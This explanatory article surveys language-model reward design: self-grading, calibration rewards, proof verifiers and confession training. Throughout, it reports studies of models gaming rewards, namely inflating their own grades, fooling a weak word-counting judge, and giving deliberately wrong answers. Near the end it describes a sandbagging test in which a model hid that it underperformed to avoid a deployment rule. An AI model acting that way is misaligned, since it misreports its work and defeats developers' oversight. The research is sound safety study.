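# Self-grading and fact-recall rewards in language model fine-tuning: how they are gamed and why accuracy may not improve

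## How a reward trains a model, and what can be wrong with it

In fine-tuning, developers take a language model that has already learned to predict text and adjust it for some purpose, such as following instructions or solving math problems. One way is to train the model to copy good answers. Another is to have it write its own answers, give each a numerical score called the reward, and change the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Training this way raises the reward, but it improves the answers only to the extent that better answers get higher rewards.

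For some tasks, an answer key or a program can supply the reward, for example by checking a sum or running tests on code. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that such checkers need problems with accessible correct answers, which many questions lack. Human raters can fill the gap, but they are slow and expensive, so researchers have tried rewards that neither a rater nor an answer key supplies during training. The model may grade its own answers, or it may be rewarded for agreeing with itself, satisfying a second model, or stating facts from a list prepared in advance. Such rewards are cheap, but they can rise while accuracy stays the same or falls.

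### From a number to a change in the model

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains by reward, calls the model under training the policy. A language model's policy is a source of answers with probabilities: to a given question it might produce one answer 40% of the time and another 10% of the time. In a typical training step the policy writes several answers to the same question, a scoring procedure gives each a reward, and the training program subtracts the group's average from each answer's own reward. The survey *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025) writes the result, the advantage, as

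A_i = r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)

where r_i is the reward of answer i and G is the number of answers. The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose the question is 17 × 24 and the policy writes 408, 398, 398 and 418. Only 408 is right. The table shows the advantages under three rewards: a point for matching the answer key, a point for matching the most common answer, and a grade out of ten that the policy gives each of its own answers, which is always ten in this example.

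| Answer | Key: reward | Key: advantage | Agreement: reward | Agreement: advantage | Self-grade: reward | Self-grade: advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 408 | 1 | +0.75 | 0 | −0.5 | 10 | 0 |
| 398 | 0 | −0.25 | 1 | +0.5 | 10 | 0 |
| 398 | 0 | −0.25 | 1 | +0.5 | 10 | 0 |
| 418 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | −0.5 | 10 | 0 |

The answer-key reward pushes the policy toward 408. The agreement reward pushes it toward 398, because the most common answer in this case is wrong. The self-grade doesn't change the policy, because it gives every answer the maximum score of ten and only differences in reward within the group affect training.

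Three methods for turning rewards into model updates recur in the experiments. The simplest is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. Each step moves the model's parameters in the direction that makes the sampled answer more likely, by an amount proportional to the reward minus a baseline (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), samples a group of answers to each question and uses their average reward as the baseline. DeepSeek sampled 64 per question. GRPO then divides the advantage, which is the reward minus the baseline, by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and limits how far one update can go. DPO (direct preference optimization) uses pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, instead of numerical rewards. It widens the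 gap in probability between the two answers relative to a frozen copy of the starting model. In its original form, the pairs come from a fixed dataset, so the model generates no new answers during training (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*).

GRPO's division by the standard deviation matters when the reward is unreliable. If one answer in 64 gets a point and the rest get nothing, that answer's advantage is about 7.9 instead of 0.98. This helps when the answer solves a hard problem. But the division also removes the size of the gaps between rewards, so a stray difference of 0.01 between otherwise equal grades affects training as much as the difference between right and wrong. Lambert notes that a later variant, Dr. GRPO, drops the division because it gives extra weight to questions on which nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong.

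### The proxy and the thing wanted

Designers usually cannot compute what they want, so training maximises a stand-in called the proxy reward. Reward misspecification is a mismatch between this proxy and the designer's aim. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) traces concern about this mismatch to Norbert Wiener's writing of 1960. Economists know a version of it as Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

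A misspecified reward can lead to reward hacking, in which the policy scores higher on the proxy without doing the intended task any better. The usual reference for the term is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind popularised the term "specification gaming" in 2020. *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* (2026) reports their definition as behaviour that satisfies the letter of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. Most writers treat the two terms as synonyms, though *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reserves "reward hacking" for what happens in training and studies specification gaming in models already in use. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) makes a more practical distinction between a scoring rule that rewards the wrong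 thing, which needs to be replaced, and a bug in the training environment, which needs to be fixed, although the survey notes that the boundary is fuzzy.

In 2022, Joar Skalse and colleagues studied whether a proxy reward can be made unhackable. As Aouad and colleagues summarise the result, outside trivial cases a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward. Otherwise, some change to the policy raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. The theorem does not show how easily training will find such a change, which is why the experiments matter.

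Wireheading is the extreme case, in which a system raises its reward by taking control of the measurement. The name recalls experiments in the 1950s in which James Olds and Peter Milner let rats press a lever to send current through electrodes in their own brains; some rats pressed it thousands of times. Tom Everitt and colleagues analysed the problem in machine learning in 2021 under the name reward tampering. A student who learns which phrases please the examiner is hacking the reward, while one who alters the recorded mark is wireheading. Most systems cannot easily change their recorded reward, but a model trained on the grade it gives its own answer writes that reward itself.

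### What happens when the proxy is pushed too far

Even a reasonable proxy can fail if a model is optimised against it for long enough. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) was an early demonstration. The team trained a reward model, a network that predicts which of two summaries a person would prefer, and then optimised a policy against its score. The summaries improved at first but got worse with further optimisation, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences. The same thing happened when the team optimised ROUGE, an older automatic score based on the words a summary shares with a reference text.

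Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, turned this observation into a measurement. Human labels cost too much for the number of readings they needed, so a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the human. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers; smaller proxy models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from those labels; and the policy then trained against a proxy while the researchers watched the gold score. They tracked how far the policy had moved with the KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Writing d for its square root, they found that the gold score R followed

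R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling

where best-of-n means drawing n answers and keeping the one that the proxy scores highest, and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. Both curves rise and then fall. For best-of-n the peak comes at d = α/2β, and at twice that distance the whole gain has gone. For reinforcement learning the gain lasts somewhat longer, to about 2.7 times the peak distance. The best-of-n formula deserves some trust, because the researchers settled on it with n no higher than 1,000 and it then held up to 60,000.

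A common safeguard keeps the policy near its starting point by subtracting a KL divergence penalty from the reward. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the penalty helped no more than stopping training early would have, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings.

In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) argue that quality falls, rather than merely levelling off, because the reward model learned from the original policy's answers. As training proceeds, new answers resemble those less, and the reward model's scores become less accurate. Lambert distinguishes this from ordinary overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised model improves its proxy score even on new questions, but the proxy was the wrong target.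 Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same reinforcement-learning curve to DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score.

Aouad and colleagues have since worked out how the safe distance depends on the data behind the proxy. In their model, the best achievable gain grows as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of labelled comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the designer allows. Past K ≈ log M, further optimisation brings no gain and risks harm. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the ceiling on the gain by only about 41%. Tests with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons fitted the law closely. With no comparisons the ceiling is zero, but this does not necessarily mean that a model that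 grades itself cannot improve. The theory assumes that the starting policy contains no information about which answers are good, whereas a real language model has learned a good deal from its training text.

### Five rewards without an answer key

The arithmetic question from earlier shows how the candidates differ. Suppose the policy has answered 398.

- With a self-grade, the policy goes on to write "10 out of 10" beneath its answer, and the ten is the reward.
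- With a self-verdict, the model receives the question and the answer 398 in a fresh prompt and judges whether the answer is correct.
- With self-agreement, a program compares 398 with the policy's other answers and pays for a match. Some versions pay for the policy's confidence instead.
- With an outside judge, a different model gives the verdict. Liu and colleagues distinguish judges that output only a score from judges that write a critique first and derive the score from it.
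- With anchor facts, somebody has chosen certain facts beforehand, and the reward checks whether the model states or remembers them.

Self-grades, self-verdicts and self-agreement add no information from outside the policy. An outside judge adds its own knowledge, and a list of anchor facts adds its compiler's knowledge, but only of the facts on the list.

The term "recall", used with anchor facts, has two meanings. In statistics, it is the share of the items on a list that an answer contains, while in psychology and ordinary speech it means retrieval from memory. A model with the source document in its prompt can score perfect recall in the statistical sense by copying. A model that names the capital of Mongolia without a document is recalling in the everyday sense, even if there is no list to score its answer against. "Coverage" is a safer word for the statistical measure.

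Recall is paired with precision, the share of an answer's statements that are good. For example, an answer graded against a list of five facts might contain eight statements, of which four match the list, two are true but unlisted, and two are false. Recall is 4/5. Precision is 6/8 if every true statement counts as good, and 4/8 if only the listed ones do. Another false statement would lower precision but not change recall, so a reward for recall alone does not penalise padding. The F1 score, 2PR/(P + R) for precision P and recall R, penalises both low precision and low recall; with the stricter precision, it is 0.62 here.

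### Three ways for accuracy not to improve

A reward can be gamed when a model can earn it through something other than correctness, such as confident phrasing, length, or a high mark written in the right place. Training then strengthens that behavior, so the reward rises while accuracy stays flat or drops.

A reward can also be uninformative. The clearest case is the column of tens in the table, where every advantage is zero. Wang and colleagues describe the same problem with an ordinary answer key, when the answers in a group are all right or all wrong. Rewards can also vary without regard to correctness, which makes the updates random. Gao and colleagues analysed rewards that are partly informative. If the proxy equals true quality plus independent noise, and both follow a bell curve, then the share of any proxy gain that is real equals the variance of true quality divided by the total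 variance. Half the gain is real if the two variances are equal, and a tenth is real if the noise has nine times the variance of true quality. True quality never falls as the proxy rises in this model, so the declines in their experiments must come from something more harmful than this kind of noise.

The remaining possibility is that performance rises and then collapses, as with the summaries of 2020. In this case the reward did carry information, and a run stopped in time would have counted as a success. Someone who tests only the final model cannot tell this from a reward that was bad from the start. Distinguishing the two requires measuring held-out accuracy (correctness on questions whose answers never served as reward) at several points during training.

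*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) reports a run that shows why the reward curve is not enough to judge whether a model is improving. The model was a search agent, which sends queries to a search engine before it answers. Its reward was a weighted sum of five parts: the F1 overlap between its answer and the correct one, a bonus for answers grounded in the retrieved passages, and penalties for the number of searches, for repeated queries and for malformed ones. At step 500, exact-match accuracy on held-out questions averaged about 26.8%. By step 1,000, accuracy had fallen to about 19.9%, although the reward stood near 0.50 and 88% of answers counted as grounded.

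The model gamed this reward even though it included a real answer key, partly because of how the group average works. When a question is so hard that every sampled answer is wrong, all the answers score zero on F1. Subtracting the group average then cancels the F1 part of the reward, so the update depends entirely on grounding and tidy searching.

Verma gives only one figure for the reward, at step 1,000, and says only that it was rising at step 500. Verma dates the split between reward and accuracy to step 1,302, but accuracy falls earlier in the reported figures. By step 1,302 the outputs had also grown long enough to hit the length limit. The collapse came back at step 1,416 after the limit was doubled, so truncation cannot be the whole cause. Changing the form of the weighted sum gave better evidence against it.

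In the new version, Verma multiplied the four behavioural terms by F1 · σ(F1), where σ is the logistic function. The factor is 0 for a wrong answer, 0.31 at an F1 of 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect answer, so good behaviour raises the reward only when the answer is at least partly right. Verma reports that the hacking stopped. The factor also removes the behavioural penalties when the answer is wrong, which seems an acceptable trade-off. Deleting the behavioural terms had not worked. With F1 as the only reward, the agent flooded the search engine with queries and training collapsed, and Verma ended that run at about step 600. The fix also works only if the model is already right some of the time. If F1 is close to zero on nearly every attempt, the factor stays near zero too, and the model has almost nothing to learn from.

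## Paying a model the grade it gives itself

In the simplest scheme, the model writes an answer y and then a grade g between 0 and 1, which becomes its reward. A model that grades itself honestly gets a reward that roughly matches the quality of its answers, but a model that always writes 1 gets the maximum. Africa and Ting (2026) prove this in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* and then test it by training two small models.

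### Why the top grade wins

The proof uses the partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions over time. At each step an agent takes an action, the world moves to a new state, and the agent receives an observation. Africa and Ting separate the intended reward, which depends on the true state, from the implemented reward, which depends only on the observation. Ordinary actions change the observation only by changing the state, as when lighting a stove raises a thermometer's reading by warming the room. But holding a match under the thermometer raises the reading directly.

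Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1. The lemma needs three assumptions:

- One action produces an observed reward of 1 whatever the state.
- The agent can take that action in every state.
- Actions that work only through the state earn at most r_task on average, and r_task is below 1.

Let γ, at least 0 and less than 1, be the discount factor, by which the agent shrinks the value of a reward for each step of delay. Manipulating the measurement at every step is worth 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). No policy can do better, because no step pays more than 1. An agent that works honestly for one step and then does the best thing possible earns at most r_task + γ/(1 − γ). The difference is

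1/(1 − γ) − r_task − γ/(1 − γ) = 1 − r_task > 0

so every honest step loses at least 1 − r_task. The discount factor cancels, which means that a more patient agent has no more reason to be honest.

With self-grading, the action is the pair (y, g) of an answer and a grade, and the manipulating action is any answer with a grade of 1. A model that grades itself honestly and is right 70% of the time earns an average reward of 0.7 per question, 0.3 less than if it always gave itself a 1. The third assumption is the most open to exceptions. If the model is always right, the honest grade is also 1, so honest grading earns just as much as manipulation. The lemma also describes the best policy, which training may not find, but this one is easy to find because the model only has to write a high number.

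Under the lemma, an optimal policy can give right or wrong answers, because both receive the same reward when graded 1. Suppose a model is right 20% of the time and at first grades its right answers 0.9 and its wrong ones 0.7. Its average reward is 0.74. Right answers receive more than this average, so training initially reinforces them. But getting every answer right would raise the average only to 0.9, whereas grading every answer 1 would raise it to the maximum without improving any answers. As all the grades approach 1, the gap between the grades for right and wrong answers closes, and the reward no longer favours right answers. Here, training itself produces the column of tens shown in the earlier table.

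### Two small models that graded themselves

Africa and Ting trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral AI's Mistral-7B on three tasks: labelling IMDB film reviews as positive or negative, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. They measured the quality of the summaries with ROUGE, the word-overlap score described earlier.

The experiment compared three conditions. In Control, the model wrote no grade and its reward was the external score. In Honest, the model graded itself, but its reward was still the external score. In Selfgrade, its reward was the grade it gave itself. Honest and Selfgrade used the same prompt, so comparing them isolates the effect of using the model's own grade as its reward.

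Training was light. The researchers used REINFORCE with a running average of past rewards as the baseline. They updated only LoRA adapters, small sets of weights added to the model while its original weights stay frozen. Each run cycled through 100 examples for 500 rounds, with one response per round.

In the Selfgrade condition, Llama's reward for summaries rose to about 0.95, while its ROUGE score was near 0.05, compared with about 0.20 under the external reward. Africa and Ting define grade inflation as the average grade minus the average accuracy. Under Selfgrade, it reached about 0.92 on summarisation and 0.20 on sentiment. Under Honest, it was still about 0.55 on summarisation, but close to zero or negative on the other two tasks.

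Africa and Ting conclude that wireheading is worst on ambiguous tasks. They suggest that when an honest attempt has a low expected reward, the certain reward from a high grade becomes the better option earlier in training. The inflation figures are weak evidence for this, because inflation cannot exceed one minus accuracy. A model that always grades itself 1 games the reward completely, but its inflation is only 0.20 if it labels 80% of reviews correctly, compared with 0.95 if its ROUGE score is 0.05.

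ROUGE is also a flawed measure of accuracy because it gives a low score to a good summary that shares few words with the reference. A reasonable self-grade of 0.7 can then look like gross overconfidence, which may explain much of the 0.55 inflation in the Honest condition. The comparison between conditions is more reliable, since both use ROUGE, and it shows that rewarding the self-grade increased inflation by about 0.37. The Selfgrade summaries also scored only a quarter as high as those trained with the external reward.

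Mistral inflated its grades under Selfgrade but kept an accuracy of 0.75 on arithmetic. Africa and Ting suggest that capable models may treat the task and the grade as two additive sources of reward, but a right answer earned nothing extra in that condition. A simpler explanation is that Mistral could already do single-digit sums and that 500 rounds of inflating grades did not destroy the skill.

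Llama's arithmetic accuracy rose slightly at the very end of its run, but within wide error bands. There is little reason to expect longer training to restore it, because the updates shrink to nothing once every grade is 1. Only a longer run could settle the question, and a run with a much larger model would be more informative still. Africa and Ting caution that larger models might resist grade inflation or find subtler ways to exploit it. They add that a model aware of its situation might inflate grades even when they do not affect its reward, for example to influence whether its developer deploys it.

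### Paying for an accurate grade

Leaving the model's grade out of the reward means training no longer encourages inflated grades, but it doesn't encourage accurate ones either. A designer who wants an informative grade can instead reward the grade for being accurate, which requires a way to check whether the answer was correct.

Weather forecasters have long had a suitable payment rule. In 1950 Glenn Brier proposed scoring a probability forecast by its squared distance from the outcome. Let q be the model's stated confidence, and let c be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The Brier penalty is (q − c)². If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected penalty is

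p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first term is zero when q = p, so honest confidence gets the best score. A rule with this property is called a proper scoring rule. The plain distance |q − c| does not have this property. At p = 0.7, the expected distance is 0.7 − 0.4q, which is smallest at q = 1, or complete certainty.

The second term, p(1 − p), is a problem when the Brier penalty is the whole reward, because it depends on the answer and is zero when the answer is certain to be right or certain to be wrong. An honest attempt with a 40% chance of being right, given with a confidence of 0.4, receives an average penalty of 0.24, while a nonsense answer given with a confidence of 0 receives none.

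In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) showed that a model can learn to exploit this loophole during training. They took a model that answered 63% of questions correctly on HotpotQA, where each question requires combining facts from several paragraphs, and trained it on the Brier penalty alone. Its accuracy fell to zero and its calibration became perfect, because it gave empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0.

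Their remedy is to add a point for correctness, so that the reward is c − (q − c)². They named the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. Its expected reward simplifies to

p² − (q − p)²

If the model reports its confidence honestly, its expected reward is p², where p is the probability that its answer is correct, so more accurate answers get a higher reward on average. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence gets 0, and an honest attempt never averages less than that.

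The result does not hold for every proper scoring rule. The logarithmic penalty is −ln q for a right answer and −ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. Its average is also lowest when the model states its confidence honestly, but the penalty has no upper limit. The table gives the expected reward of a model that reports honestly.

| Chance of being right | Brier penalty alone | Correctness minus Brier | Correctness minus log |
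|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | −0.16 | 0.04 | −0.30 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 0.8 | −0.16 | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

With the log penalty, a deliberately wrong answer earns more reward on average than an honest attempt with less than about a 65% chance of success. Damani and colleagues tested this with a toy task. The model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw, or it could answer −1 with a confidence of 0. When trained with the Brier version, it predicted correctly 34.4% of the time. When trained with the log version, it almost always answered −1 and scored zero.

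On HotpotQA, however, the log version did not collapse, reaching 59.5% accuracy compared with 62.1% for the Brier version. Damani and colleagues think that whether the hack appears depends on the data and the size of the model. The toy prompt also gave the model the escape answer, whereas on HotpotQA the model would have had to discover on its own that it could answer wrongly on purpose.

The penalty must also not be too large relative to the bonus for correctness. Damani and colleagues prove that the reward always favors accuracy only if, at every confidence level, the penalty for a right answer exceeds the penalty for a wrong one by no more than the bonus. Under the Brier penalty the largest difference is 1, so a one-point bonus is just enough. If a designer doubles the Brier penalty but keeps the same bonus, the expected reward becomes 2p² − p. This is negative when p is between 0 and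 one half, so a deliberately wrong answer again earns more.

### Calibration improves, and accuracy mostly stays put

For the main experiments, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. They removed none, one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer each question, so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. The model wrote its reasoning and answer, then an analysis of what might be wrong, and then its confidence in the answer. They measured calibration by the expected calibration error, which sorts answers into bins by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins.

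On HotpotQA, training on correctness alone gave 63.0% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.37, while RLCR, which also rewards calibration, gave 62.1% and 0.03. On six datasets that neither model had trained on, RLCR had higher accuracy (56.2% compared with 53.9%) and a lower calibration error (0.21 compared with 0.46). In a separate run on math problems, RLCR reduced the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10, with accuracy of 72.7% compared with 72.9% for correctness alone. Asking the correctness-trained model to analyse its uncertainty, without rewarding it for calibration, reduced its error on HotpotQA only to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

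The self-grade became much more informative, but the answers on the training task did not improve. The stated confidences can still improve accuracy after training. When Damani and colleagues sampled several answers per question and weighted each vote by its confidence, the result was more accurate than an ordinary majority vote. RLCR gets more out of labels, but it requires an answer key for every training question, so it can't help a designer who has no labels.

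Later experiments give mixed results on whether the calibration term lowers accuracy. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained the newer Qwen3-8B on math. On the 2024 AIME, an American school competition, RLCR scored 32.8% and ordinary GRPO scored 40.0%. On the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench v5, they scored 26.7% and 32.0%. But the AIME has only 30 problems, and the averages over five math benchmarks were much closer, at 56.5% for RLCR and 57.4% for GRPO with a stated confidence. RLCR scored higher on the easier MATH-500 problems.

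Ma and colleagues explain the loss as a conflict between improving accuracy and improving calibration. If a model is more confident when it is right, updates that make it more accurate also make it more confident, which is harmful if it is already overconfident. Their derivation probably overstates the conflict, because it differentiates the calibration loss only through confidence and leaves out that higher accuracy also narrows the gap between an overconfident model's confidence and its accuracy.

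Another possible cause is the RLCR formula itself, which gives a right answer 2q more reward than a wrong one stated with the same confidence q. On a hard problem where the model properly states 0.2, a right answer therefore gains only 0.4 over a wrong one, instead of a full point. This would be consistent with losses concentrated on the hardest problems. However, GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which cancels the effect if all the answers to a question have the same confidence.

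*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* proposes a fix, DCPO, which rewards two parts of the output separately. The reasoning and answer tokens receive only the correctness reward. The confidence tokens receive a reward for closeness to a target, which combines whether the answer was correct with the share of sampled answers to the same question that were correct. DCPO scored 41.6% on the 2024 AIME and averaged 60.8% over the five benchmarks, with a calibration error of 0.128. When Ma and colleagues trained the whole output on the same rewards combined, average accuracy fell to 57.3% and the calibration error doubled.

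Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found no such loss with the same model and training data. RLCR scored 65.3% over eight math datasets, against 64.2% for training on correctness alone, and the two were almost equal on eight non-math datasets. They used a different variant of GRPO and more benchmarks, so the disagreement may come from training details. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that changing the weight on the Brier penalty trades accuracy against calibration without consistently improving both. Overall, the evidence suggests that the loss in accuracy ranges from nothing to a few points on most tests and is occasionally larger on hard ones.

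Models also use few confidence values, which is harder to fix. Wang and colleagues sampled answers from three recent models before any calibration training, and fewer than 5% of the stated confidences were below 0.5. Qwen3-8B's confidence still clustered after RLCR. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath than on MATH-500, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

The confidence values cluster because the policy learns only from what it samples, and the update for any value is proportional to the probability of writing it. If the model almost never writes 0.2, training almost never reinforces it, even when 0.2 would have earned more. The clustering also weakens the guarantee behind RLCR, which assumes honest confidence. A model that is right 30% of the time but writes 0.9 has an expected reward of 0.09 − 0.36 = −0.27, less than the zero it would get for a deliberate error.

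Wang and colleagues therefore train the model to express a wider range of confidence levels before reinforcement learning starts. Their method, CalibSFT, samples 50 answers to each question and gives each answer a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and the answer's correctness (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 20 of the 50 are right, the right answers get a target of 0.7 and the wrong ones 0.2. The model then trains on equal numbers of examples at each target, but learns reasoning only from the correct answers. With this preparation, RLCR's calibration error on math fell from 14.5% to 8.6%, and accuracy rose from 65.3% to 67.2%. CalibSFT needs the same labels as RLCR.

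Other recent work has the same aim but changes how the model expresses confidence. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the reward of correctness minus Brier score and also uses confidence stated during the reasoning. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) finds the same clustering in written confidences, including those from RLCR and DCPO. Its method weights each answer's update by the gap between confidence and outcome, so confident mistakes and unexpected successes count for more. The paper reports gains in accuracy and calibration on math and code.

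### When the answer key is a verifier

A proof has no final number to check against an answer key, so RLCR cannot score it directly. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) train a model to grade proofs and use its grades in place of the key. They had noticed that a model asked to write and assess a proof in one go tended to mark it correct, even when a separate verifier easily found flaws.

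DeepSeek trained the verifier first. It collected 17,503 competition problems, generated proofs, and had mathematicians grade a sample of the proofs as 1 for complete, 0.5 for minor gaps or 0 for fatally flawed. The verifier's reward was 1 minus the difference between its grade and the expert's. A verifier could therefore earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right grade while reporting errors that did not exist. To prevent this, DeepSeek trained a meta-verifier, also on expert grades, to check whether the reported errors existed and supported the grade, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score. The average quality of the verifier's analyses, as the meta-verifier judged it, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's grades were no less accurate.

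Next, the proof-writing model learned to produce a proof followed by its own analysis and grade. For correctly formatted output, its reward was

0.76 · s + 0.24 · (1 − |s′ − s|) · m

where s is the verifier's grade for the proof, s′ is the model's grade for its own proof, and m is the meta-verification score for its analysis. Take m to be 1. A complete proof that the model grades correctly earns 1. A flawed proof earns 0.24 if the model admits the flaw and nothing if it claims success.

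Unlike the Brier penalty alone, the 0.24 does not encourage deliberate failure, because a good proof earns more. Suppose an attempt has probability p of being complete and otherwise fails outright. If the model grades it 0, its expected reward is 0.24 + 0.52p, and if it grades it 1, its expected reward is p. The larger of the two is never below 0.24 and always rises with p. The distance |s′ − s| is not a proper scoring rule, so the model learns to state the most likely grade instead of a probability, which is all the designers need for a three-level grade.

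Later rounds needed fewer human labels. The system analysed each new proof many times independently and had the meta-verifier check any reported flaws. If the meta-verifier upheld enough of the analyses that gave the lowest grade, the proof received that grade. If it confirmed no flaws, the proof received a 1. Unclear cases went to experts or were dropped from the data. In the last two rounds this procedure replaced human grading entirely, and Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with expert judgement.

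The resulting model used its own grades to decide whether to keep revising. On 31 problems from the shortlist for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the proofs it graded highest out of 32 attempts scored well above the average attempt. The team's own verifier assigned those scores, but experts graded the competition results, which used a much larger search with many proofs and checks per problem. In the competitions, the model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam undergraduate competition, where the best human score was 90. The comparisons were between the finished model and other companies' models, so they do not show how much the self-assessment term contributed. The scheme also rewards the verifier's mistakes, because when the verifier accepts a flawed proof, the model earns full marks for both the proof and its own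 confident grade.

### Rewarding a confession separately

*DeepSeekMath-V2* adds the rewards for the proof and the self-assessment together. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) separates the two kinds of reward more strictly. The model first answers the user and receives the usual reward. A second message then asks for a confession, a report that lists what the answer should have achieved, whether it did, and where the model was unsure. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty. This score does not affect the reward for the answer, so a model that cheated keeps that reward and gets more by admitting it.

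OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and did not confess in 4.4% of cases. OpenAI defines this as a share of all cases, so the share of misbehaviour that the model did not confess depends on how often it misbehaved. That share would be about 9% if the model misbehaved in half of all cases, and 44% if it misbehaved in a tenth of them.

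A more revealing experiment used a weak judge to reward both the answers and the confessions. The task was to write sentences with a set number of words, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to put "(12)" after a sentence that did not have twelve words. The judge's scores for the answers went up while their true accuracy went down. But the confessions became more honest, until the model admitted nearly every failure.

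*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains the difference by effort. Writing the sentences correctly is hard, so deceiving the judge is the easier way to earn the answer reward. Admitting a wrong word count is easy, and even a weak judge can check a specific error once the model has confessed it. In their account, honesty earns more reward as long as the judge is more likely to accept a true confession than a false denial.

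That condition could fail for subtle misconduct. If a judge catches only one false denial in a hundred but misunderstands one in ten truthful accounts of complicated tampering, a model earns more by denying the tampering than by admitting it. A model also cannot confess to an error it has not noticed, and OpenAI found that most missed confessions happened for this reason.

Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a newer round of training. Little changed where the model had behaved well, but where it had misbehaved, it became more likely to report a failed objective instead of saying it was unsure. Results got worse on a test of sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. In most of those cases the model admitted to giving wrong answers but did not say that it was trying to avoid a rule against deploying models that scored too well.

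Confession training needs a judge model but no labels showing whether the answer complied. Barak and colleagues see this as its main practical advantage, because developers can add confessions to any reinforcement learning task, including those without an answer key. Confession training does not make the answers more accurate, and OpenAI presents it as a monitoring tool.

Even when the answer and the confession are rewarded separately, training one can change the other, because the same weights produce both. *Split Personality Training* (2026) points out that honesty training could affect performance on the main task. Its method instead trains a LoRA adapter to report honestly and keeps the adapter switched off while the model answers, so this training cannot change the answers.

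## Training on the model's own verdicts

With a self-verdict, the model judges its answer in a separate prompt, so it can no longer get full reward just by writing a high grade beside the answer. In the simplest version, training reinforces only the answer's words, so the model can increase its reward only by writing answers that it accepts as judge.

Even without outside information, this reward can raise accuracy if the model recognises right answers more reliably than it produces them.

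### When checking is easier than producing

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure this advantage as the generation–verification gap. They sample many answers to each question, have a judge score them, and discard the low-scoring ones or give them less weight. If J(f) is the accuracy of model f, and J(f_g) is the accuracy of its answers after judge g has filtered them, then

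gap(f, g) = J(f_g) − J(f)

When a model judges itself, f and g are the same.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time. When it grades its own answers, it accepts 80% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it accepts 32 right ones and 18 wrong ones, so 64% of the accepted answers are right, 24 points above the model's original accuracy. A model that learned to imitate the accepted answers perfectly would be right 64% of the time.

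The gap is positive whenever the judge accepts right answers to a question more often than wrong ones. The judge's overall accuracy is a poor measure of this gap. If a model is right 90% of the time and accepts all its own answers, its verdicts are 90% accurate but the gap is zero.

*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of gap between judging an answer and producing one. Computational gaps arise because checking a solution can take less work than finding it. Aesthetic gaps are like being able to recognise great prose but not write it. Factual gaps are like being able to pick a name from a list but not remember it unprompted.

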